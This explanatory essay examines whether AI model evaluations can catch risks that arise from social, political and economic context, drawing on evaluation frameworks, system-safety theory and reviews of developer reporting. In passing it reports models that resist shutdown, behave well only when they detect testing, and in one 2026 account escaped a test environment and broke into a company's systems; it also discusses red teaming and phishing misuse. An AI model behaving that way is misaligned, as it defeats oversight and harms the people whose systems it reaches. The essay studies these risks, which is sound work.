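# Can evaluations catch AI risks that come from social, political and economic context?

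## What model evaluations test, and what is meant by risk from context

A model evaluation measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do or tends to do, either alone or together with its tools and filters. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and the results sometimes change the release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A context-dependent risk is a possible harm whose likelihood or size depends on users, institutions, markets or politics as well as on the model, so a test of the model alone covers at most part of it.

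On 25 May 2023, Google DeepMind announced a framework for testing general-purpose models for extreme risks. In the announcement, *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, Shevlane (2023) wrote that evaluation is "not a panacea". He warned that some risks could "slip through the net" when their causes lie largely outside the model, in society, politics and the economy. He wanted other risk assessment tools to be used alongside the tests, and a wider commitment to safety from industry, government and civil society. The post gives no example of a risk that tests could miss in this way, but the paper behind it discusses the subject in more detail.

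### The 2023 framework and its limits

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could do great damage if someone used it for that purpose. The paper lists nine capabilities to look for, including breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, helping to build weapons, and escaping onto other machines and running copies there. Alignment evaluations measure whether the model tends to use such abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing long-term goals that neither the developer nor the user gave it. The paper defines "extreme" damage as on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order.

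One of DeepMind's early tests was a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to lead an unsuspecting person into saying a word the testers chose beforehand. A high score shows some skill at steering a conversation, but not who would use that skill or on whom.

One proposed rule of thumb addresses part of this gap. It says developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself is misaligned. The rule therefore accounts for malicious users, who are one part of a model's context, but it makes no similar assumption about fragile newsrooms or labour markets.

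The results were meant to inform decisions at each stage. Before a large training run, developers would test smaller or earlier models to try to forecast how the new one would turn out. They would repeat the tests during the run and should delay or pause it if a result was worrying enough. They might then change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before release, tests by the developers and by outside researchers and auditors would inform a risk assessment covering whether to release the model and with what guardrails. Developers would often release the model in stages, monitor it throughout, and write new tests in response to what they found. The framework therefore already let evaluators learn from real-world surprises, but only after the model had some exposure to the world.

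The paper lists six limitations of model evaluation. The first is factors beyond the AI system. For example, a model might later use newer models as tools and gain abilities it lacked when the developer tested it, or human civilisation might turn out less resilient to powerful AI than people expected. The second is unknown threat models, since nobody can anticipate every path to extreme harm and a very capable model could find paths of its own. The other four are model properties that are hard to uncover, capabilities that emerge only at larger scale, an immature ecosystem of outside evaluators and auditors, and too much trust in the results. The paper concludes that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient. It also excludes structural risks, the ones most bound up with social, political and economic forces, on the grounds that model evaluation "sheds less light" on them.

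### Missed in the model, or never in the model

That list mixes two failures that call for different remedies. In one, the test misses an ability or tendency the model already has. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. A model can also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment. These are serious problems, but a better test of the same model would in principle solve them.

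In the other failure, testers could know everything about the model and still not know whether harm will follow, because the cause lies outside the model. Shevlane's remark about social, political and economic forces refers to this failure. Unknown threat models can involve either failure, since an unforeseen path to harm may depend on an untested ability or on an institution that nobody thought to examine.

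Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons for a harmful output. An intrinsic reason is a factor in the AI system or its training that the system could in principle predict. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. They give the example of a joke about death that would normally be funny, told to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. They define misalignment as having intrinsic reasons, so examining the model is enough to assess it, at least for specific inputs. They say that assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks requires looking at the broader deployment context.

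Some context can be built into a test, however. If the user had mentioned the funeral and the model had joked anyway, the fault would lie in the model, and a tester who thought of putting mourners into the prompts could find it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which came out of workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office, says that an evaluation gives meaningful information about a risk only if it takes account of the pathway from model to harm and of matters such as access conditions and platform integration. An evaluation may therefore catch a risk whose cause lies outside the model, but not if it examines only the model.

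### Model, system, deployment, society

Four terms help describe how much a given test covers. The model is the trained network. The system is the model plus the technical components around it. Definitions of the system differ slightly. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) includes the filters on inputs and outputs, while *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also includes tools, interfaces and scaffolding, the software around a model that organises its work. A deployment is a system in use by particular people for some purpose. Society is what lies beyond any single deployment, including the economy and public institutions.

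Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing models both with and without their technical additions, which covers the first two terms. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar division. It names seven kinds of impact that evaluators can examine in a system with no fixed application, such as stereotypes, privacy and environmental costs. It places five others, such as inequality and concentration of authority, in a societal context. Each item on the first list leads to at least one on the second, so a test of the system can give a clue to a social effect without measuring it.

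Three adjectives for risk also need sorting out, because authors use them differently.

An emerging risk is a new or newly important risk with little record to learn from. Bengio and colleagues apply the term to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, including some with documented harms. Weidinger and colleagues use it more narrowly, for risks that people anticipate from foreseeable capabilities, and call a risk established once someone has observed the harm.

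A structural risk comes from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues count a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. Like the 2023 paper, they set these risks aside, because the remedy often requires "new norms or institutions" that a developer can hardly supply.

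"Systemic risk" causes the most confusion. In general use it means a risk to a whole system, such as an economy. Bengio and colleagues classify labour-market effects and risks to human autonomy as systemic, and *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI and the environment, uses the term for harms that cross sectors, arise mainly from AI's integration into social and economic infrastructure, and spread through feedbacks. In EU AI law it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that tying the term to high-end capabilities is a conceptual error. Capability tests look like the natural way to assess systemic risk if the term covers only risks that stem from high-end capabilities, but less so if it also covers risks to the labour market.

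### Three layers, with misinformation as the example

Weidinger and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a testing scheme that takes context into account. They drew on system safety, a school of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how parts and people interact, as well as in the failure of single components. The scheme has three layers: capability evaluation of the AI system itself, human-interaction evaluation of people using it, and systemic-impact evaluation of the society, economy or natural environment around it ("systemic" is used here in the general sense). They use misinformation as a worked example.

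Evaluations at the capability layer test whether the system states falsehoods. Testers check its output against sources such as Wikipedia, or use question sets such as TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model gives false answers it learned from human writing. The resulting rate of false statements is a poor measure of how often the system deceives people, because some false output, such as a generated video of a cat scuba diving, will fool hardly anyone.

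Evaluations at the human-interaction layer can test whether people believe a model's output. Experimenters show people synthetic content and measure whether they can recognise it or whether their opinions shift afterwards. The results depend on the audience and the format. Some research has found that people believe synthetic misinformation more readily as video than as text. Product design can also have unexpected effects. For example, labelling some items as fake can make the unlabelled ones seem more accurate.

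The systemic-impact layer concerns whether trust in public information changes. This depends partly on norms about sharing information and on whether fact-checking institutions exist. Researchers can try to anticipate such a change before release, but according to the paper they can measure it only after many people have used the system for some time. The methods it suggests include population-wide studies of trust in the media, like those researchers have already done for social media, and counts of false synthetic content in circulation.

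Different teams can work on all three layers at once. A good result at one layer does not guarantee a good result at the next. For example, people may stop checking a system that seldom errs, and then be badly misled when it does. Most existing evaluations nonetheless test the capability layer.

### Where the missing factor lies

The layers show where to look, but they group quite different causes together. Asking which fact about the world a tester would have needed but did not have is more informative. That fact may concern any of at least six things: the user, the deploying institution, the number of simultaneous users, the market, politics, and society's defences. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) offers a similar map, from technical faults through human and organisational ones to the wider ecosystem. It warns that such a map does not show how frequent or severe each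 problem is, which is also true of the list here.

Risk from context is easiest to see in the user's own circumstances. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro everyday questions about health and money. Another AI model then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic person and once for a person with a detailed profile. One question was how to lose weight without gyms or expensive diet plans. The answer recommended eating a bit less and weighing yourself once or twice a week, which is reasonable advice for most adults. But the profile described a 17-year-old girl recently recovered from anorexia, for whom such tracking can trigger a relapse. Across the highly vulnerable profiles, ratings fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe), and adding the details that users said they would disclose did not fully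 close the gap.

Part of that drop may come from the scoring rules, which allowed the AI judge to take a point off for highly vulnerable users. The ratings were also not formally validated against human experts, though the weight-loss case is convincing without them.

The institution that deploys an AI system can affect how well it works, even when the users are experts. Shah and colleagues note that medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth rather than through digital records. An AI system that reads only the records may make a poor decision as a result, though it might do well in a hospital that records everything.

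Some effects depend on how many people use the same model. If most novelists take plot ideas from the same model, their books may become more alike, whereas one novelist doing so would have little effect. Weidinger and colleagues discuss this worry as "algorithmic monocultures", and add that a harm too small to detect in individual interactions can become visible across a whole population.

Shevlane and colleagues give an example of risk that comes from the market. Scores on dangerous-capability tests often rise with a model's general ability, so a developer that sees a competitor's scores may learn that it is falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. In that case, publishing the scores would add to the danger even if they were accurate. This comes close to a structural risk in the sense above, because one company's restraint would not remove the pressure on the others. A risk can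 also depend on context without being structural. In the teenager's case, a model that first asked about eating disorders could have avoided the harm.

The harm an error does depends partly on its political context. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) examined headlines that language models generated for US political news. A model might leave a false claim uncorrected in a story about tax policy, or in one that targets a marginalised group during a high-profile political event. A metric that counts corrections would score the two errors the same, though the second may do far more harm.

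The last contextual factor is society's resilience, meaning the ability of people and institutions to avoid, withstand and repair harm. In May 2023, an AI-generated image spread widely on Twitter and led several news outlets to falsely report an explosion at the Pentagon. The US stock market briefly dropped, according to Weidinger and colleagues. A capability test could have established beforehand that an image generator can produce a convincing picture of an explosion, but no test of the generator would have shown whether editors would verify the picture before reporting on it.

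## Theory: why the same model can be safe in one setting and harmful in another

The false report of an explosion at the Pentagon needed both a convincing image and editors who did not check it. Engineers, computer scientists, political scientists and scholars of technology have given general reasons why harm often has both technical and human causes. Several of their arguments are relevant to evaluation, though some prove less than their slogans suggest.

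### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Weidinger and colleagues took their system-safety approach largely from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) describes accidents in which no part broke, such as the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As expected, the spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so they had programmed the software to shut down the engines when it received them, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but nobody had specified that the software should ignore the leg sensors while the craft was more than forty metres up.

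Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are different properties, and *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), a paper on healthcare, states that "Safety depends on context, while reliability does not." Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Engineers can largely measure it on the part alone, although she notes that heat or magnetic interference can change it. Safety is the absence of accidents, and accidents depend on how parts interact with one another, with people and with organisations. A test of one part leaves those interactions out, so it cannot establish that the whole is safe. Her example is a gun, which works equally well in an empty desert and in a crowded mall but is less safe in the mall.

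The same fault can also have different outcomes on different occasions. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A few years earlier a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its doors open and arrived without incident. On the *Herald*, the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who normally stayed to check had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule, and the captain had no indicator light to warn him. The car deck had no dividers, so the water ran to one side when the ship turned.

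This argument shows that a system can be unsafe even if its parts passed their tests. It does not make those tests useless, and Leveson says systems theory should add to the analysis of parts without replacing it.

Applying the argument to AI raises two difficulties. First, a spacecraft has a parts list, so engineers can at least try to analyse the interactions, but a general-purpose model goes into thousands of products whose makers the developer may never meet. This makes testing the model alone less informative, but it also makes Leveson's remedy, analysis of the whole system, much harder. Second, a chatbot, unlike a valve or a gun, can sometimes pick up its context from the conversation or ask for it, as in the weight-loss case.

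Even a good analysis of the whole system goes out of date. Leveson follows the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who held that organisations under cost pressure drift towards the edge of safe practice through many small decisions that each make sense locally. She thinks managers can predict this drift and watch for early signs of it.

### Requests that look harmless

How much context a model can pick up is also the crux of a dispute about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reason roughly as follows:

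1. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts outside the conversation.
2. A malicious user can keep those facts from the model.
3. Without them, the model must either help honest and malicious users alike or refuse both.
4. So changes to the model alone cannot stop this kind of misuse at an acceptable cost.

The essay's main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link or file. The text may say only that a project deadline is near and that the details are attached. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. Disinformation is similar, because a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading frame afterwards. The essay cites research in which true but misleading content on social media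 increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false content did.

The phrase "at an acceptable cost" is an interpretation, but a correction to the essay supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery as an exception, a harm that developers can prevent in the model. They withdrew the exception after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether someone has consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to refuse all requests for nude images, whereas refusing all requests for emails would be hard to justify. A developer could therefore block either misuse in the model, but refusing all emails would deprive honest users of more. The exceptions they kept are sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text, where the output is a problem however it is used.

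O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. Given the exceptions, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

The claim that a malicious user can hide the context also weakens as models do more of the work. A user who asks for a single email reveals very little, but one who has an AI agent collect personal details from social media, write the email, take over the account and conceal the traces reveals nearly the whole crime. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also has a weak point in its treatment of biological weapons, which rests on the empirical claim that the information is easy to find online and the hard steps are obtaining materials, culturing cells and spreading the biological agent. A model that became good at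 guiding laboratory work would weaken that claim, though most of the questions it received might still look like ordinary biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that evaluators change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to get harmful results out of a model. They would use it to find out what new things attackers can do, so that others can strengthen defences outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They think it pointless to use red teaming to ask whether anyone can misuse the model, since "the answer is always yes".

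### Harm without a culprit

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) examines harms for which, unlike phishing, there may be nobody to blame. Its example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to bring about a war that many argue was largely the result of defensive decisions. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, they contributed to the war while working as designed.

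The general argument is that a technology changes what people stand to gain or lose, and some incentives lead competent, well-meaning people to take dangerous risks. Others in their place would do the same, so changing one person or one machine barely reduces the danger. Anyone who looks only for misuse or malfunction will therefore miss the cause.

Nuclear deterrence shows how AI might have such an effect. Deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, states might fear losing that ability and escalate first in a crisis, perhaps in fighting that involved no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not claim to know how plausible this is. In this scenario, the tracking system's accuracy makes the world more dangerous, but a test of the system would show only that it was accurate.

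Incentives also affect how people build and use AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

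This case supports the argument less clearly than the railways do. One manager who insisted on keeping the brake enabled could have prevented that death, so the crash would not count as structural under Shah and colleagues' definition. A test of the whole car, configured as it was on the road, might also have exposed the problem. The incentives explain why the engineers took the risk and why others might take a similar one.

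*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, notes that if structural risk means risk with especially important structural causes, the category has vague boundaries and overlaps with misuse and accidents. It therefore seems more useful to ask about incentives in every case than to sort harms into structural and non-structural ones.

### Too early to know, too late to change

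Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit that the effects of new technology are very hard to predict. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had described a dilemma that follows from this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy and daily life have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

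Developers test AI models before release, when they can still retrain them, but effects on public trust or employment can be measured only once people depend on the technology. Faster product cycles make this worse. Leveson writes that a basic discovery once took about thirty years to become a commercial product and now takes two or three, which leaves little time for careful testing.

The dilemma describes a tendency, and how strongly each half applies varies by case. Developers can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) recounts that Anthropic suspended access to a model shortly after releasing it in June 2026, because of a US government directive, and that the government later lifted its restrictions. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded to their own machines, and withdrawing a model does not give dismissed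 translators their jobs back.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than rely on better forecasts. Staged release of AI models follows a similar idea, though it works best for harms that show up among the first users.

### Losing influence though every system obeys

In some cases the correction might never come at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their own institutions without any AI system rebelling. In outline:

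1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them, for example as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and artists.
2. AI systems may come to fill these roles better or more cheaply, and competition will push firms and governments to let them.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose leverage over them, including some of the leverage behind formal rights such as the vote.
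4. Losses in one area spread to others, for instance when companies use wealth from AI to influence legislation.
5. Humanity could therefore lose most of its influence, perhaps for good, even if each AI system did what its owner wanted.

The argument already assumes that the systems are obedient, so passing an alignment test offers no reassurance, and the argument has to be judged on its other steps. There is some historical support for the idea that people have more influence over governments that need them. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil have less reason to listen to their citizens than governments funded by taxes. But Norway has abundant oil and a healthy democracy, and many countries support pensioners whose labour they no longer need. Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, though nobody knows for how long. AI would also have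 to replace people very thoroughly, since even a small group of workers can bargain hard if nothing runs without them.

The step from delegation to permanent loss is the largest. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not establish permanent loss. People may hand over many decisions and still be able to overrule the system, replace it, or reform the institution that uses it. The loss would become permanent only if they could no longer do any of these things.

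This suggests asking, for example, whether a tax office would still function without its AI system, and who there has the authority to switch it off. No test of the model would answer these questions, because the answers depend on the tax office. Usage records can show individuals deferring to a chatbot over their own judgement, but that is still several steps from the outcome that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

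### From a test score to a number of harms

A small calculation shows how much context can matter when the model stays the same. Suppose that

expected harmful events = users × share in a risky situation × success rate in the model test × share not stopped by safeguards

"Success" here means that the model produces the harmful output. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Small pilot | Mass release |
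|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Share in a risky situation | 1% | 1% |
| Success rate in the model test | 10% | 10% |
| Share not stopped by safeguards | 10% | 50% |
| Expected harmful events | 1 | 5,000 |

The model and its score are the same in both columns. The mass release has a thousand times as many users, and its safeguards let through five times the share of harmful outputs. The score still matters because halving it would halve the number of events in either column, which would mean 2,500 fewer in the mass release.

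In practice, the factors are not independent, so simply multiplying them can give a badly wrong answer. People in a risky situation may describe it in ways that make the model fail more often. If the model failed for 30% of them and for 10% of everyone else, a test on a representative sample of users would give a failure rate of 10.2%, almost the same as before, but the number of harmful events would triple, to 3 and 15,000. Safeguards may also miss the very outputs that the model gets wrong, especially if developers trained both on similar data.

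Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in a universal formula, because different pathways to harm depend on different factors. Some harms, such as a decline in trust in the news, may not consist of separate events that can be counted.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The formula also leaves out who the errors affect. Suppose three employers screen the same job applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified ones. If their errors are independent, all three reject 0.1% of qualified applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they share one model that makes the same errors for each of them, all three reject the same 10%. Out of 10,000 qualified applicants, the shared model would leave 1,000 rejected by all three employers, compared with 10 if the errors were independent. Each employer that tests its own screening would find a 10%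 error rate in both cases.

The total number of wrongful rejections is also the same, at 3,000. Independent errors spread them across about 2,710 people, nearly all of whom get through at another employer, while the shared model concentrates them on 1,000 people, whom all three employers reject. No employer could discover this from its own records, because that requires comparing decisions about the same applicants across employers.

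Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop means one disease can destroy everything. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In the paper's model, competing firms rank candidates imperfectly and take turns to hire. The firm that hires second benefits from using a separate ranking, because the first firm has already hired the top candidate in the shared one. As a result, firms that all adopt one algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if it is more accurate than any single firm's own judgement. Each firm may still do best for itself by adopting the algorithm, which makes this a structural problem as well.

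Real cases lie between the two extremes in the example. Human recruiters share prejudices, so their errors were never fully independent, and two employers may set up the same model differently. Researchers need to measure how closely the errors of different models match.

### What a missing ability rules out

The best argument for testing models is that a model cannot cause a harm in any setting if the harm requires the model to have an ability it lacks. In the formula, a success rate of zero makes the number of harmful events zero, however many users there are and however weak the safeguards. Similarly, a gun that cannot fire will not shoot anyone in the desert or in the mall. This reasoning is valid, and it limits Leveson's claim that nobody can assess the safety of a component in isolation.

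The argument works best for harms that require a rare skill. Few people can find an unknown flaw in well-defended software or grow a dangerous pathogen. A model that cannot help with either adds little to those dangers, and evaluators can say so without knowing who will use it. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb suits such harms well because it assumes the user intends harm.

Testing a model's abilities is much less helpful for harms that need only ordinary skill. Current chatbots can all write a plausible email or summarise a news story, so a test for these abilities would not separate a harmful deployment from a harmless one. Ability tests also miss harms that come from wide use. The shared hiring model caused harm because three employers used it, and this required no special ability.

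Shevlane and colleagues warned that new tools can give a model an ability it lacks. For example, someone could connect a model that cannot find software flaws to a scanning program. There may also be another route to the same harm. Sienicki and Sienicki note that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but claims about the overall risk still require examining the alternatives.

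Showing that a model lacks an ability is also hard. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the hypothetical mass release above, 3% would mean 1,500 harmful events. More attempts would narrow the range, but only for the kinds of prompts and tools the testers thought to try.

Finally, the next model may have an ability that the current one lacks. According to Domino and Weedon, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Once models can do such things, evaluators can no longer rule out the harm on the grounds that a model lacks the skill, so the setting matters again. Independent investigators described several human design decisions and configurations that contributed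 to the break-in.

### Context as an excuse

Explaining harm by its context can let a developer blame users, employers and regulators instead of fixing a fault in its model. A developer could use Leveson's account of failure to justify this. In one of her examples, a driver brakes too late and hits the car ahead. By her account, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them for so late a stop. A company might similarly argue that its chatbot did not fail when it harmed a vulnerable teenager, because nobody designed it for such a user.

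Leveson wants investigators to consider all the causes of an accident without ranking them, and to give priority to the measures that will prevent the most future losses. She rejects the assumption behind the excuse, that a cause outside the model makes a cause inside it less important. If an easy change to the model would prevent a harm, the developer should make it, even if many other people also made mistakes. But an inquiry that doesn't assign blame may prevent the next accident and still leave the victims of this one without compensation.

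Developers also control much of the context. They decide who gets access to a model, which tools it can use and what they monitor. Weidinger and colleagues observe that the interactions between their three layers can be complex but are often still within developers' control.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies benefit instead from the belief that safety is a model property, because they would then be liable only when a model's safety guarantees failed. They think developers should morally bear some of the social costs of misuse, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but they know of no legal tool to enforce this. As a first step, they would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Domino and Weedon make a similar complaint from a human rights perspective. They write that when people treat risk as something inside the model, responsibility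 for it falls to the AI companies and their technical experts, and questions of accountability and rights become secondary.

Although these replies show that context does not excuse developers, developers may still use it as an excuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe an incentive for developers not to look for some risks. A developer that finds its model producing dangerous text can train it to stop and so avoid bad press. But if it finds that the model is useful for hacking in ways it cannot prevent, it would have to admit that it was releasing the model knowingly, so it is better off not finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead this kind of testing, but they advise caution about who funds it. Until shortly before they wrote, much of the evidence on language models and biological weapons had come from groups funded by a small number of effective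 altruism organisations.

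## Reviews of existing evaluations: what is tested and what is not

Researchers can partly establish which risks developers look for, and which they don't, by listing existing evaluations and reading what companies publish about their models. Two large reviews have done this, one in 2023 and one covering models released up to September 2025.

### The map from 2023

Alongside their three layers, Weidinger and colleagues published a survey of safety evaluations for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. They and their reviewers listed every evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. To be included, a paper or online report had to give results from a generative system and describe either a set of inputs with a metric or the use of a method such as red teaming. The survey sorts the entries by type of output, type of harm and layer.

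They found three gaps. First, some harms had few or no tests, especially leaks of private or hazardous information, loss of human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental damage. Second, evaluations rarely tested the systems in context, either with people using them or for their effects on society. Third, three quarters of the evaluations tested text output, only four tested audio, and none tested video.

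Even a large number of tests can cover a narrow range of harms. The map included 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, but 17% of these covered bias about gender and occupation. Several tests for discrimination covered only binary gender or skin colour, and not traits such as age, religion and disability. Weidinger and colleagues therefore do not treat a large number of tests as a sign that a risk is covered, though they do treat the absence of tests as a clear sign that nobody can currently evaluate it.

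The shortage of tests in the outer two layers has several possible explanations. Weidinger and colleagues suspect that companies set the pattern by publishing mainly capability tests when they launched large models. Timing probably mattered too, because ChatGPT was less than a year old and effects on society take time to appear. The rules for inclusion also left out suitable methods that researchers had not yet applied to generative AI. Finally, the paper acknowledges that the map covers only what one group of people knew about, so its proportions are rough, and they are now three years old.

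### What developers report about their own models

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. It scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A source got 0 on a topic if it reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague statement such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail for readers to make sense of it.

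Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned data and moderation labour.

These two averages probably overstate the difference. Reuel and colleagues found many of the third-party sources by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a paper on bias entered the sample because it evaluated bias. But they scored each developer's release report on all seven topics, whether or not the developer had tried to cover them. On the other hand, the figure of 0.77 looks too high for the release reports alone. Academic developers had the highest average of any group, also 0.77, so the average for all developers should be lower. Weighting the paper's quarterly averages by the number of models gives about 0.56.

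The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues report a decline for bias too. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. The decline for bias is less certain across the industry, because the average score rose to 1.09 in the last quarter they studied, its highest level since early 2023, though that quarter included only eleven models.

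The researchers interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers to find out why topics drop out. Some described practical difficulties, such as a lack of staff or of good methods for most of the topics. Others described choices that developers had made. One said that such evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies reported nothing on the environment because it had become a touchy subject. The environmental scores fit the explanation that developers chose not to report, because developers had already shown that they could report the figures. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common either reason is.

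Third parties can fill some of the gaps in what developers report. They can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but they cannot find out how many moderators a company employed or how much computing power it used. One interviewee said that some providers of computing power will not disclose the zip codes of their data centres, which researchers need to estimate environmental impact.

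The review covers only the seven topics that Solaiman and colleagues assigned to a system with no fixed application, so it does not measure how often anyone evaluates effects on society. Reuel and colleagues left out the other half of that scheme, including trust, inequality and concentration of authority, because those effects depend on how people deploy a model. A developer could therefore score 3 on every topic without studying any effects on society. The scores also reflect how fully a source reports an evaluation, regardless of the evaluation's quality, so a detailed account of a badly designed bias test would earn a 3.

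### What a score measures

Judging a test's quality means asking whether it measures what its makers claim it measures, which is called construct validity. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that testing generative AI raises the same problem social scientists face when they measure democracy or ideology. People disagree about what such concepts mean, and nobody can observe them directly. The paper recommends separating the loose everyday idea, a precise definition, the procedure for measuring it, and the resulting numbers.

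Its main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers would first choose the groups, for instance women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They would then define demeaning text by patterns a reader can spot, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Finally, they would train annotators to count these patterns in a sample of the model's output.

An evaluation can go wrong in how it defines what it measures or in how it carries out the measurement. The definition might leave out slurs or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", and disabled people are more likely to notice such omissions. Or the definition might be sound, but a software bug drops one of the counts from the total. Writing the definition down separately lets the people affected challenge it, which would be much harder if it were buried in the scoring code.

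According to Wallach and colleagues, two widely used tests for stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, go straight from a general definition to a procedure. Crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so it is unclear what the scores mean. A more careful test would come with evidence of its validity. Its scores should differ from those of a test for text that is merely hostile, and should be higher for prompts that mention the groups in question.

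Wallach and colleagues also hold that judging a measurement's validity requires knowing its purpose and the population it covers. A count of demeaning phrases might be good enough for comparing two models, but a company that used the same count to block output could stop a disabled user from getting help with an essay about insults she had received.

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 cases in which they judge that a system did well on its benchmark but badly in use. They describe three patterns: a convenient measure replaces the thing that matters, a short-term result stands in for a lasting one, and a good average hides failures for some groups.

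US health providers used software to select patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's healthcare, which its users treated as a sign of need. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients had on average 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of the people enrolled automatically, instead of 17.7%. A harder test of cost prediction would not have exposed the problem, because the mistake was using cost to measure need.

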